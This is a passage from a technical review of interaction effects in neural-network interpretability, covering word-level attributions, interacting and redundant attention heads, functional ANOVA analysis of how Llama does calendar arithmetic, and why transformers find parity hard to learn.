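Zhang and colleagues interpret the early phase as the model removing noise patterns it had learned. That may be right, and the link with the growing gap in error supports it. But small irregularities in the outputs would also produce high-order interactions that cancel out in a Möbius expansion. Repeating the analysis with Fourier coefficients would help to separate the two explanations.

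### Reading a list of 200 terms

Two hundred coefficients are a lot for a person to read, even though they are very few compared with 2³⁰⁰. Both *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* list this as a limitation. Sanchez and Yu, who grade explanation methods on five levels of evidence, give SPEX partial credit on three. They consider the other two unaddressed, namely whether different readers would understand its output in the same way and whether it has led to new predictions that someone then confirmed. Rewriting the trolley problem with synonyms is a small step towards the second of these.

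A program can use the list without anyone reading it. It can compute Shapley values and most other common scores from the coefficients with a formula, or search for the few words whose removal would change the output most. Butler and colleagues found that removing words chosen this way changed the output over 20% more than removing words chosen by the LASSO. The same search also works for parts of the network.

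In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) propose that human readers start with the ordinary scores, one per word, and break down only the interesting ones. Their method divides a word's score into the part it has when all the other words are hidden and the parts due to each of the other words. These parts add up to the original score. In a small transformer that adds integers, for example, the score of a negative number came mostly from its interaction with the minus sign in front of it.

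The drawback is that every interaction becomes a relation between two words. A four-word interaction, like the one in the trolley problem, would appear as several separate pairs, and a reader could not tell from these that the model's mistake involved all four words together.

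## Attention heads: do a model's internal parts contribute separately?

One can also leave the prompt intact and switch off parts of the network instead of hiding words. The decomposition then has one yes/no input per part. Most studies use attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads in parallel, and GPT-2 small has 144 in total.

### Outputs that add and effects that do not

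A transformer looks well suited to an additive description. Every head and every feed-forward block adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream:

final activations = token embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs

The logits are a linear function of this sum, apart from a normalisation step that rescales it. If the rescaling is held fixed, a logit splits exactly into direct contributions from the components.

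Removing a component does more than delete its direct contribution. Later components take the residual stream as input, so their outputs change too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the size of the resulting interaction when one replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt:

interaction = δₕᵀ H δᵣ

Here δₕ is the change in the head's output, δᵣ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and H is the average curvature of the remaining computation. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it grows with the size of both changes.

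### Backup heads

Researchers have studied this question most closely in GPT-2 small, with sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The output they measure is the logit of the right name, "Anna", minus that of "Tom". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and eight "backup" heads can do much the same job. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of these heads to zero.

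| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 0 |
| Three name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The separate losses add up to 0.58, less than half the loss from removing both groups. This is the OR pattern, in which either group can compensate for the loss of the other. For a random set of heads of the same size, the separate losses added up to roughly the loss from joint removal.

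Even so, the function in the table is mostly additive. If each group is present half the time, independently of the other, the main effects are ±0.32 and ±0.33, the interaction is ±0.18, and the additive share is 87%. The main effects also predict the joint loss exactly, since 2 × (0.32 + 0.33) = 1.30. Single removals fail to predict it because they test each group only while the other is present and can compensate, whereas a main effect averages over the other group being present and absent.

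Removing the name movers deletes a direct contribution of 2.52, and other heads compensate for most of it. The backups replace 1.11, as their contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads replace 1.17. Some of these 133 normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two such heads.

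Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their original outputs, which caused a further drop of 0.57. So the backups' response to the removal matters, as well as their presence. Normalisation could have produced some of this response, because it scales up a smaller residual stream, but about 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained when the scaling was held fixed.

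A completely dormant backup head looks the same as a useless head while the name movers are working, so Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their effect grows after the name movers are removed. The change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed heads. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time.

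Compensation also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training and might be expected to encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual heads on ordinary training text. It found imperfect compensation for many heads in later layers, across model sizes and families.

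### Heads that need each other

Heads can also interact in the opposite way. In the same GPT-2 task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from a prompt that contains no repeated name. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

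*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to what came next the previous time. Removing the five main ones destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In the four models where these five heads mattered on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of their group came to well over the effect of removing the whole group at once. This can happen when two heads form a chain, because removing either one does as much damage as removing both.

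A single signed score per pair can hide these differences. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that such scores mix up what a part contributes alone, what it duplicates from other parts, and what it contributes only in combination with them. Their method estimates the three separately and distinguishes redundant from synergistic heads in the GPT-2 circuit.

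### A history exam for Llama

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. The task was to answer 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a standard benchmark.

They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, set the outputs of the remaining heads in the group to zero, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. They then fitted ProxySPEX and an additive surrogate, the LASSO, and used each to choose which heads to keep. A third method took the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size.

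On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were the most accurate in all three layer groups at all three pruning levels, so the interactions carry information that holds for new questions. But small gaps between the methods could be due to chance, because an accuracy of 70% on 111 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Butler and colleagues also split the variance of the ProxySPEX surrogate into single-head terms, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. They chart the split without stating percentages. Interactions, especially those within a layer, account for a markedly larger share of the variance in deeper layers.

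This trend is surprising because heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none takes another's output as input, and only a third of the possible pairs lie within a layer. The deepest layers also have the least computation after them that could combine the heads' outputs.

One possible cause is that, after zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied each layer's remaining output by the inverse of the fraction of heads kept. Keeping 16 of 32 heads, for example, doubles the output of each remaining head, so a head's effect depends on how many others in its layer remain. But if everything afterwards were linear, this rescaling would turn only 3% to 4% of the variance into interactions, and that share would be the same at every depth.

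Using accuracy as the output could matter more, because it adds the kind of saturation suspected in the film review classifier: an answer is right whenever its logit margin is positive. Suppose the margin is perfectly additive and roughly normally distributed across subsets. If p is the fraction of subsets that give the right answer, t is the distance of zero from the average margin in standard deviations, and φ is the normal density, then

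additive share of correctness = φ(t)² / (p(1 − p))

This equals the earlier limit of 64% if half the subsets give the right answer, but falls to 12% if 98% do. So if removing late heads rarely changes an answer, accuracy will look highly interactive even when the logits are additive. Averaging over 120 questions weakens the effect because different questions depend on different heads. Repeating the experiment with logit margins would show how much of the trend remains.

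### Additive models of whole networks

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses logit margins and finds that additive models often predict the effects of removing components well. Its method, COAR, zeroes many random sets of components and fits a linear regression to the resulting margins.

They treated GPT-2 as 64,512 weight vectors and tested it on short stories. They treated Phi-2, another small language model, as 55,552 blocks of weights and tested it on yes/no questions about a text. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual margins for new sets of removed components.

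| Model | 1% removed | 2.5% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The squared correlations at 2.5% suggest that the additive fit explains roughly 72% of the variance for GPT-2 and 44% for Phi-2. The true additive shares are probably higher, because estimating so many coefficients from 200,000 runs for GPT-2 and 100,000 for Phi-2 leaves considerable sampling error.

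These figures describe nearly intact networks, with 2.5% of components removed. At that rate, a given component and its backup are both missing in about one run in 1,600, compared with one in four when half the components are removed, as in the Llama experiment. A high additive share when few components are removed is therefore compatible with strong interactions when half are removed.

As with the name movers, removing components one at a time is a poor way to estimate even an additive model. For an image classifier with 5% of its components removed, predictions from single removals correlated with the actual results at 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that removing a single head made little difference for most samples. Its own method removes many heads at once, and it needed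 fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness when it removed more than half at a time.

### What takes the place of a removed part

Shah and colleagues stress that zeroing a component gives later layers an unusual input rather than truly removing the component. A common alternative is to replace the component's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the part of its contribution that is the same on every prompt.

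Replacing a head's activation with its average instead of zero can substantially change the additive share. Suppose the output is the product of two heads' activations, and each activation is 3 on the current prompt and 2 on average. Keeping or replacing each activation gives four possible outputs. With zeros, they are 9, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance. With averages, they are 9, 6, 6 and 4, and the interaction accounts for about 2%. Averages stay closer to the original activations, so the curvature of the function matters less.

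When a head's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, the measured effect depends on that other prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a prompt with no repeated name, and one name mover appeared crucial or minor depending on which run they modified. Inserting its normal output into a run on the other prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, but replacing its output in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. The gap between these numbers is the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

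Across all heads, the rankings from the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.51. The correlation was 0.92 when the other prompt differed only in having the two names swapped. The formula for the interaction predicts this increase, since a more similar prompt changes the activations less.

### Learned features instead of heads

The additive share also depends on how one divides the network into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The features add up by design at the layer it reads, but their effects on the language model's output may not add up.

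In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features for each prompt, kept or removed each with probability ½, and measured the model's response. They tested six behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the main effects left only 2% of the variance unexplained on a typical prompt. For comparison, they mixed the same 16 contributions into 16 arbitrary new ones with the same total, which raised the unexplained share to 12%. The share was higher for the mixed contributions than for the learned features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

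Copying and subject–verb agreement were more additive than recalling facts in all three models, so results for one topic, such as US history, may not carry over to others. In eight of nine comparisons, the unexplained share was lower in late layers than in early ones, the opposite of the trend for Llama's heads. The arbitrary mixtures usually showed the same decline, which suggests that it occurs partly because less computation remains after late layers.

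Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model instead of removing ones already present. They added combinations of 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 exam questions. On new combinations, main effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Some of the 39% is estimation error, because the pairwise fit estimated 137 coefficients from only 512 combinations. The share due to interactions among three or more features is probably closer to 30%.

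## Calendar arithmetic: interactions inside a language model's activations

Decomposing prompts or attention heads describes a model's output, while decomposing the activations layer by layer shows where in the model an interaction first appears. Arora and colleagues did this for a question about dates. A typical prompt mentions a conference between January 13 and March 13, says that this is as long as the time between May 13 and another date, and stops just before that date. The correct continuation is "July".

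Call the first two months A and B and the third one C, and number the months from 1 to 12. The answer is

D = C + B − A (modulo 12)

where "modulo 12" means that the count starts again after December, so two months after November is January.

The main experiments use the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model ranks the right month first in 62.2% of prompts and among its top three tokens in 85.4%. Three months picked at random would include the right one 25% of the time. Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations of months in ten versions of the prompt, which differed in the name, the day of the month and the word for "conference".

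### Why the answer is a pure three-way interaction

Suppose we know that A is January and B is March, but we don't know C. The answer is two months after C, so each of the twelve choices of C gives a different answer. The same is true if the unknown month is A or B instead. Knowing any two of the months therefore gives no information about the answer.

Let g(D) be any quantity that depends only on the answer, such as the logit that a perfect model gives to "July". Its average with A and B fixed is

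E(g(D) | A, B) = (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(12)) / 12

which is the same number for every A and B. The other two pairs give the same number, and so do the averages with only one month fixed. Functional ANOVA builds the main effects and pairwise interactions by subtracting such averages from one another, so all six of these terms are zero. The three-way term carries the entire variance. The additive share is 0%, and even a GA2M with all three pairwise tables would have an R² of 0.

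The gap B − A is a pure pairwise interaction for the same reason. With either A or B fixed, the gap takes each value once as the other varies. Anything in the activations that depends only on the gap must therefore be in the A–B term, and anything that depends only on the answer must be in the three-way term.

These results require every combination to occur equally often. Leaving out prompts that repeat a month would make the first two months give some information about the answer. For example, if they were January and March, C could be neither of them, so the answer could be neither March nor May. Arora and colleagues therefore computed the terms from all 1,728 combinations, and only then set aside the 408 with a repeated month. They excluded these prompts because their interactions are unusually large and could dominate the results. Some of them also need no arithmetic, since the answer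 is C whenever A and B are the same.

### Splitting the activation at the last token

Arora and colleagues split the last token's activation after every layer into a mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. Each term is a vector of the same length as the activation. The months are independent by design, so the variances of the terms add up exactly to the activation's total variance.

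Earlier work split activations in similar ways. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separated the average effect of a token's position from that of the text it appears in, and *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) did much the same for image patches. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) studied prompts about months and weekdays, and explained the activations one function at a time. The researchers chose each new function by looking at what the previous ones had left unexplained, whereas the terms of fANOVA don't depend on such choices.

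The size of the interaction seems to depend on what the model has to predict. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from several random processes. They divided the variance among the process, the current token and their interaction. For rolls of a biased die, where the next roll depended only on which die it was, the interaction's share never exceeded 1.3%. When the next token depended on both the process and the current token, the share grew from less than 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last.

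For the calendar prompts, Arora and colleagues describe each interaction with two numbers. One is the mode fraction, which measures how closely a term follows the quantity of interest. For the A–B term, they sort the 144 pairs of months into twelve groups by their gap and replace each pair's vector with its group average. The mode fraction is the share of the term's variance that remains, so it is 1 if the term depends only on the gap. For the B–C and C–A terms, they sort by the gap between those months, and for the three-way term, by the answer.

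A random pairwise term has an expected mode fraction of 11/121, or 0.09. Every row and column of a pairwise table must average zero, which leaves 11 × 11 = 121 independent ways for the table to vary, and 11 of them depend only on the gap. For a random three-way term, the expected fraction is 11/1,331, or 0.008.

A term can be tiny even if it follows the gap perfectly. The energy fraction measures the term's size as its share of the variance of the whole activation, which is a Sobol' index computed over all the activation's components together. It leaves out the mean, which accounts for most of the growth of activations from layer to layer.

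In Llama-3.1-8B, all three pairwise terms closely follow their gaps in the middle layers. The A–B term's energy fraction peaks at layer 15 and starts to fall around layers 17 and 18. At that depth, the three-way term's energy fraction rises sharply, and the term begins to follow the answer. The model seems to compute the gap first and then add it to C, but the measurements alone don't show that it uses either term.

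### Removing a term, or keeping only one

To test this, Arora and colleagues changed the activation at the last token after one layer, let the remaining layers run normally, and checked whether the right month was still among the top three. They subtracted one interaction in the ablation test and kept only one interaction and the mean in the replacement test.

| Interaction | Follows its gap or the answer | Accuracy after removing it | Accuracy after keeping only it and the mean |
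|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | At all depths after the early layers | Falls most around layers 15–17 | Holds up until about layer 17 |
| B–C | Mainly before layers 17–18 | Hardly changes at any layer | Falls sharply around layers 14–15 |
| C–A | Mainly before layers 17–18 | Hardly changes at any layer | Falls sharply around layers 14–15 |
| A–B–C | From layers 17–18 | Falls sharply after layer 17 | Exceeds the unmodified model's after layer 17 |

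Keeping only the A–B term at layer 15 preserves accuracy because this deletes C only at the last token. The token for the third month is intact, and later layers can still read it. For the same reason, replacing the activation with its mean does little damage in early layers. As a control, Arora and colleagues measured how far the model recovers from the mean alone. At layer 15, it recovers much further with the A–B term.

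They also checked whether the three-way term depends on the A–B term by removing the A–B term at layer 15, letting the model run, and repeating the decomposition at every later layer. The three-way term did not rise at layer 18 as it usually does. Some of its organisation by the answer returned in later layers, but its energy fraction stayed far below normal.

### Organised but unused

Removing the B–C or C–A term hardly matters, although both follow their gaps closely.

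Arithmetically, the C–A term could play a role in computing the answer. The answer is C plus the gap between A and B, but it is also B plus the gap between A and C. If A is January, B is March and C is May, then C is four months after A, and four months after B is July. A model could solve every prompt this way, and the activations contain a term that tracks exactly the gap between A and C. Only the interventions indicate that Llama instead adds the gap between A and B to C.

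Control prompts suggest where the unused structure comes from. In one, the three months are the dates of three talks, and the model has to name the second. In another, it has to name the month after C. Neither task requires a gap, and each answer depends on only one month. The pairwise terms still followed the gaps closely, though they had little energy. The three-way term was negligible in both controls and in a third that replaced the months with fruits.

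*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of geometry to ordinary text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. The paper proves that simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such frequencies, place the months on a closed loop. Large language models contain a similar loop. The loop largely survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those between musical chords.

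A loop for single months would be enough to produce interactions that follow a gap. If each month sits on a circle at an angle of 30 degrees times its number, then multiplying the coordinates of two months and adding the products gives

cos(30°A) cos(30°B) + sin(30°A) sin(30°B) = cos(30°(B − A))

which is a pure interaction that depends only on the gap. Attention scores are sums of products of this general kind. A model that compares months for any reason could therefore produce such a term without having any use for it.

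*Everyone Was Right* found something similar in small networks trained on artificial languages. Even when the language was purely additive, networks with a nonlinear layer had a small but detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance. In language models, the study could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy, using only what remained after removing the main effects. It did not test whether the models use this information.

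*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) did run such a test for numbers. Swapping one direction of a number's activation changed which number the model selected, while swapping the rest changed which number it read out. The paper likewise concludes that decoding information from a direction does not show that the model uses it for a particular operation.

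The B–C and C–A terms are smaller than the A–B term, so removing them changes the activations less, which weakens the evidence that they play no role. In one version of the prompt, the A–B term at layer 15 had an average length of about 3.3 when the two months differed, compared with 1.2 for the B–C term and 1.7 for the C–A term. The replacement test strengthens the evidence, because across models, keeping either of these terms did about as well as keeping the mean alone. A more direct test would be to add vectors that change the gap between A and C and check whether the answer changes. Arora and colleagues ran this kind of test only for the A–B and three-way terms.

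### Why less can be more accurate

From about layer 18, the mean and the three-way term alone gave higher accuracy than the complete activation. This surprised Arora and colleagues, who suggest that the other terms interfere with the computation in the last layers.

The earlier derivation makes this plausible. Suppose that the last few layers convert activations into logits roughly linearly. The A–B term then adds the same amounts to the twelve months' logits whatever C is. The right answer moves through the whole calendar as C varies, so on average the term favours the right month no more than any other. The same is true of the main effects and the other pairwise interactions. These terms act much like noise, helping in some prompts and hurting in others, so removing them makes the right answer stand out.

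The argument is only approximate, because in prompts with three different months the answer is never B or C, so a main effect that lowers those months' logits would be slightly useful. The argument also applies only to late layers, since at layer 15 the model still needs the A–B term to build the three-way term.

The gain also doesn't offer a practical way to improve the model, because isolating the three-way term for a single prompt requires knowing which months the prompt contains and averaging over all the other combinations of months.

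### Steering the answer

Ablation shows that a term matters, but not that the model uses the term's structure. If the model reads the gap from the A–B term, changing the gap in that term should change the answer by the same number of months.

Arora and colleagues averaged the A–B term over all pairs with the same gap, which gave twelve vectors. They subtracted the vector for the actual gap from the activation and added the one for a different gap. In the example with January, March and May, replacing the vector for a gap of two months with the one for six should change the answer from July to November. Replacing the gap vector raised the logit of the new answer most effectively between layers 15 and 17. Vectors for the answer, averaged from the three-way term, became effective at layer 18.

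The method is equivalent to a common steering technique that uses the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. When all combinations are equally frequent, every term except A–B averages to zero within a group of prompts that share a gap, so the group averages isolate the A–B term. If the design is unbalanced, the difference between two groups could also include main effects and other interactions.

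### From hours to months

The next experiment used prompts about hours, such as a conference between one o'clock and three o'clock on a Monday. Arora and colleagues removed the A–B term from a month prompt and inserted the term for the same numbers from an hour prompt, so that one and three o'clock stood in for January and March. This restored most of the lost accuracy. A steering vector that combined the two domains also shifted the answer as expected. The model therefore seems to represent "two later" in a similar form for hours and months.

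The exchange worked less well in the other direction. In both Llama models tested, terms from month prompts left accuracy on hour prompts below the unmodified model's. The three-way term transferred inconsistently in general. This is unsurprising because the term is so close to the answer, and the model must eventually output either a month or an hour.

The three-way term transferred better between domains after Arora and colleagues rotated one domain's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the prompt versions and tested it on the rest. This improvement is weaker evidence of a shared code than direct transfer, partly because the test prompts used new names and dates but the same combinations of months. Also, if the twelve answers were equally far apart in each domain, a rotation could match them in any order, so a good match would show only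 that the distances were similar.

### Other models and the limits of the design

Arora and colleagues found the same sequence in all seven base models they tested. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had 3 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers adapted the wording to each model and also used weekdays and musical notes, which both have a cycle of seven. They could run the hours test only on the two Llama models, because the others split numbers like 12 into separate digits. In every case, removing the A–B term hurt performance at an earlier layer than removing the three-way term did, and removing the B–C or C–A term had little effect. In the Gemma models, the shift from the A–B term to the three-way term was spread over several layers.

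In all of these tasks, the three inputs come from the same cycle, and a simple formula gives the single correct answer. The number of prompts also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the natural next step is to mix different concepts, including ones without a cycle or a definite answer.

All the interventions also act only at the last token. They can change the entire activation there, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced single heads, so nothing at that position bypasses the intervention. However, the other tokens still carry the original months, and a term that has no effect at the last token could still matter elsewhere in the prompt. As with zeroed components, a drop in accuracy in the replacement test may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

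### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, took the opposite approach and arrived at the same depth of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They studied individual neurons using questions that state the gap, such as which month is six months after August. The model answered 82% of these correctly for gaps of up to twelve months, and most of its errors were on questions whose answer fell in the next year.

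Feucht and colleagues found that the model answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, rather than moving around its circle of months, as one might expect. To find the month six months after August, which is month 8, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. To show this, they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". Copying from the month question into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. The model had often computed the right sum even when its final answer was wrong.

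Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of the feed-forward block at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10, but none has a period of 12.

These neurons also show how a network can produce an interaction. Each one multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation. In about 17 of the 28, when the question concerned months, weekdays or hours, one number depended on the starting point and the other on the gap. Such products can combine into a function of the sum, as in

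cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

The timings in the two studies are consistent. Feucht and colleagues found that the gap reaches the last token at layer 15, where Arora and colleagues found the A–B term in use. At layer 18, the starting month and the gap disappear as separate quantities, the result appears, and the three-way term takes over. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions in which the model must infer the gap, so their account omits the step that the A–B term covers.

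The two accounts seem to disagree about what layer 18 contains. Arora and colleagues describe a three-way term that follows the answer, which repeats every twelve months, while the neurons follow a sum that does not. But the mode fraction can't easily distinguish the two. Suppose the model adds a gap of 0 to 11 to a month from 1 to 12 and represents the sum as a point on a circle with a period of 10. Over all combinations, the three-way term then has a mode fraction of 0.81, although nothing in this representation has a period of 12. The mode fraction is 0.42 for a period of 5, and 1 for a period of 2, because adding 12 never changes whether a number is odd or even. We would therefore expect a sharp rise from nearly zero under either account. Sorting the three-way term by the plain sum as well as by the answer would help decide between them.

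Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) later found related neurons without starting from arithmetic. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they searched ten million ordinary text passages for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are repeatedly important together. One group has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that the model needs for addition. In a passage about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model correctly continued with "three", but with these eight neurons switched off, it gave "four" a higher probability.

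## Parity and multi-step reasoning: when low-order terms are not enough

The answer to the calendar questions depends on all three months jointly, and knowing only two of them doesn't help predict it. The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity likewise depends on all the bits jointly, however many there are, and knowing all but one doesn't help predict it. For two bits, parity is the XOR function discussed earlier.

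Let sᵢ be +1 if bit i is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Parity, coded as +1 for even and −1 for odd, is then the product s₁s₂…sₙ. If the bits are independent fair coin tosses, even and odd are equally likely as long as any bit is unknown. All lower-order terms are therefore zero, and the term that contains all n bits accounts for the entire variance.

A surrogate without this term has an R² of zero, however many other terms it includes. For 20 bits, the 1,048,574 terms of orders 1 to 19 together explain none of the variance. The table shows the total number of terms up to each order, excluding the constant.

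| Highest order included | Terms for 20 inputs | Terms for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 166,750 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 79,375,495 |
| 10 | 616,665 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| All | 1,048,575 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Yet parity is easy to compute. A program can start with "even", read the bits one by one and reverse its answer at every 1. Parity also has only one term, so it is as sparse as a function can be, but SPEX searches for sets of up to five words and would miss that term in any longer string.

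The result depends on the reference distribution. If each of 20 bits is 1 with probability 0.01, main effects account for 66% of the variance of parity, because about 98% of the strings contain at most one 1 and parity is additive on those strings. If the probability is 0.1, their share falls to 0.15%.

### Average sensitivity

Average sensitivity measures how strongly a function reacts to changes in single bits. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define it as

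as(f) = average over all strings x of ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))²

If the outputs are +1 and −1, a flip that reverses the output contributes 2²/4 = 1. Average sensitivity is then the average number of bits that would reverse the output if flipped alone.

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so the average contribution of bit i is the total variance of those terms. As in Owen's mean dimension, the sum over all bits counts each term once for every bit in it:

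as(f) = 1 × D₍₁₎ + 2 × D₍₂₎ + … + n × D₍ₙ₎

Here D₍ₖ₎ is the variance of all terms of order k together. If the total variance is 1, these are variance shares, and average sensitivity equals the mean dimension. For 101 fair bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Additive share |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 100% |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | 8.0 | 64% |
| Parity | 101 | 0% |

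### Why transformers struggle to learn parity

Transformers can represent parity, but researchers have repeatedly struggled to train them to compute it. Even when training succeeds on short strings, the solution tends to fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily.

Hahn and Rofin attribute the difference to how a transformer must achieve high sensitivity. Attention averages over tokens, so a single bit in a long string usually has little influence. Without layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, flipping one bit of an n-bit string changes the activations at other positions by an amount proportional to 1/n. For parity, each of these tiny changes must reverse the answer. Normalisation can amplify them, but only if the activations vary very little before rescaling, and a slight change in the model's weights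 breaks that condition.

Hahn and Rofin prove a version of this for very long inputs. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights are shifted slightly in a random direction. For functions with outputs +1 and −1, sharpness is at least about as(f)/n, the average sensitivity divided by the input length, if the model is wide enough for its depth. This bound is 1 for parity, which is also the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority, the bound approaches zero as the strings get longer. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points that training is unlikely to find and can easily move away from.

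Experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits fit this account. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. The proof does not describe how training proceeds, and it covers only encoders, in which every token attends to every other, not the decoders that generate text.

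However, average sensitivity doesn't fully determine which functions are hard. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, once inputs are long enough, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes the output. Majority also has many such strings. Parity has none, and neither has the first-bit function, because flipping the first bit always changes its output. The theorem therefore rules out the first-bit function, which is perfectly additive, but allows majority, which is 36% interactive.

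In practice, transformers learn the first-bit function well, so these limits have little bearing on strings of ordinary length. Kövér and colleagues also consider the small constant that prevents division by zero during normalisation. When this constant is included, no fixed transformer can recognise any non-constant function of the bits at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence.

Parity is also hard to learn because partial solutions don't improve predictions. Suppose the label is the parity of 5 unknown bits out of 100. There are about 75 million possible sets, and a learner that has found four of the five bits still predicts no better than chance, so its R² is again zero. Gradient training therefore lacks the small improvements it relies on. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that gradient-based algorithms of finite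 precision need many iterations for this kind of problem if the training data contain only the final answers. When the data include correct intermediate parities, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update.

### Four bits, one step at a time

A language model can write intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought or a scratchpad. For parity, the natural steps are running parities. Each one combines the previous parity with the next bit. For the string 1011, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

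| Step | Next bit | Previous parity | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (start) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The string has three ones, so the final 1 is correct. A model that answers immediately must compute a function of order four with an average sensitivity of 4. With running parities, every step after the first is an XOR of two values, with order two and an average sensitivity of 2. A string of 100 bits takes more steps, but the order and average sensitivity of each step don't increase.

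The steps are low-order but not additive. XOR has no main effects, so the additive share is still zero at each step. A GA2M could represent each step exactly, but a GAM could not represent any of them.

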